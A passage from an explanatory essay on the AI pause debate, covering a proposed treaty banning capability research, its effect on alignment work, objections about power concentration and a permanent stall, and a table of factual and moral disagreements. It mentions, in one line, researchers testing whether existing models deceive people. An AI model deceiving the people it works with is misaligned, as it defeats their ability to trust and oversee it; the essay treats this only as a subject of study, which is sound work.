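The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or makes violations harder to detect, while allowing specialised work such as self-driving cars. Officials would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. This is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

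Some alignment work would fit easily within these limits. Without training a better model, researchers could study the inside of an existing one or test whether it deceives people. New training methods would be harder to accommodate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models safer and more useful. A researcher who invented something similar under the treaty would presumably need permission to try it in a monitored run.

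Automated alignment research is a harder case still, because Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, and the systems that Carlsmith hopes will do alignment research could probably do capability research too. MIRI's proposed halt would allow much of the alignment work that uses today's models but rule out the kind Carlsmith considers most promising.

Opponents of a pause add that alignment research did poorly when researchers had no capable systems to study. Before 2020, researchers mostly worked on theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments. A halt now would still leave them with models far more capable than any available then.

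### The case against restraint itself

Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator that builds no aircraft can approve new ones while competing manufacturers keep their secrets from each other, but rival countries have no neutral body that both trust with their secrets. They might therefore merge their AI projects, or one country might use military superiority to impose limits on the rest. Policing research on algorithms would also require frightening levels of surveillance. *AI pause will likely backfire* goes further and argues that enforcing a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

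Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their treaty, but they think the present course is much worse because a private company may build superintelligence first, which could leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon and someone will be able to control it. If it is far away, the treaty's new powers are the more immediate danger. Carlsmith suggests reducing that danger by dividing oversight among several bodies and setting an end date for their powers.

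Restraint could also help authoritarian countries, either because only democracies slow down or because a shared pause gives other countries time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks some people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off, though Scher and colleagues do admit that their treaty would give up America's lead. In 2024, Amodei proposed an alternative in which a coalition of democracies first gains an advantage in AI and then offers other countries a share of the benefits if they accept its terms. This could answer the objection about authoritarian countries, but it would strengthen the other objection to restraint by concentrating power in the coalition.

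The remaining objection is that a pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on huge investment, and that a pause would frighten investors away, leaving AI to advance only as fast as chips improve. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than running even a moderate risk of extinction.

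Grace finds this fear hard to understand, because people will not forget about AI if it is so valuable. Grace compares the fear to that of a person on fire who refuses water in case they never get warm again. The fear has some historical support, since American companies started almost no nuclear reactors for decades. But those companies had other ways to generate electricity, whereas there may be no comparable substitute for superintelligence.

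The fear of a permanent stall also conflicts with the overhang argument that progress would jump when a pause ends. The same pause could not lead to both, so a critic has to choose which is more likely.

### Facts, probabilities and taking part

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate now. Others are about the probability of future events, for which evidence can only narrow the range of reasonable estimates. The table lists the main disagreements.

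| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much does alignment research improve capabilities? | Fact | Measuring the effect of past alignment methods on capability |
| Do resignations change public opinion? | Fact | Surveys before and after a resignation |
| Will governments agree to a global pause? | Probability | Progress on smaller agreements and on verification |
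| Can alignment succeed within months? | Probability | Trials of automated research on problems without a ready-made test |
| Would a leading company stop in time? | Probability | A conditional pause now, with outside checks |
| Would development restart after a long pause? | Probability | More cases of technologies that people stopped and later resumed |
| Is it wrong to help build something that might kill everyone? | Morality | Argument, not measurement |

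Evidence and argument can change minds on at least some of these questions. Herd and cousin_it (2026) revised their statements in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* in response to each other until neither wanted further changes. They report that each convinced the other on many points and that their positions moved much closer.

The moral question would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts and the odds. Suppose an alignment researcher at a frontier company knew that staying would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. Someone who judges actions only by their results would tell the researcher to stay, since that would save thousands of lives on average. But someone who thinks certain acts are wrong regardless of their results might say it is wrong to help build a machine that could kill everyone, even to make it slightly safer. Mowshowitz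 usually rejects such rules but finds this one persuasive.
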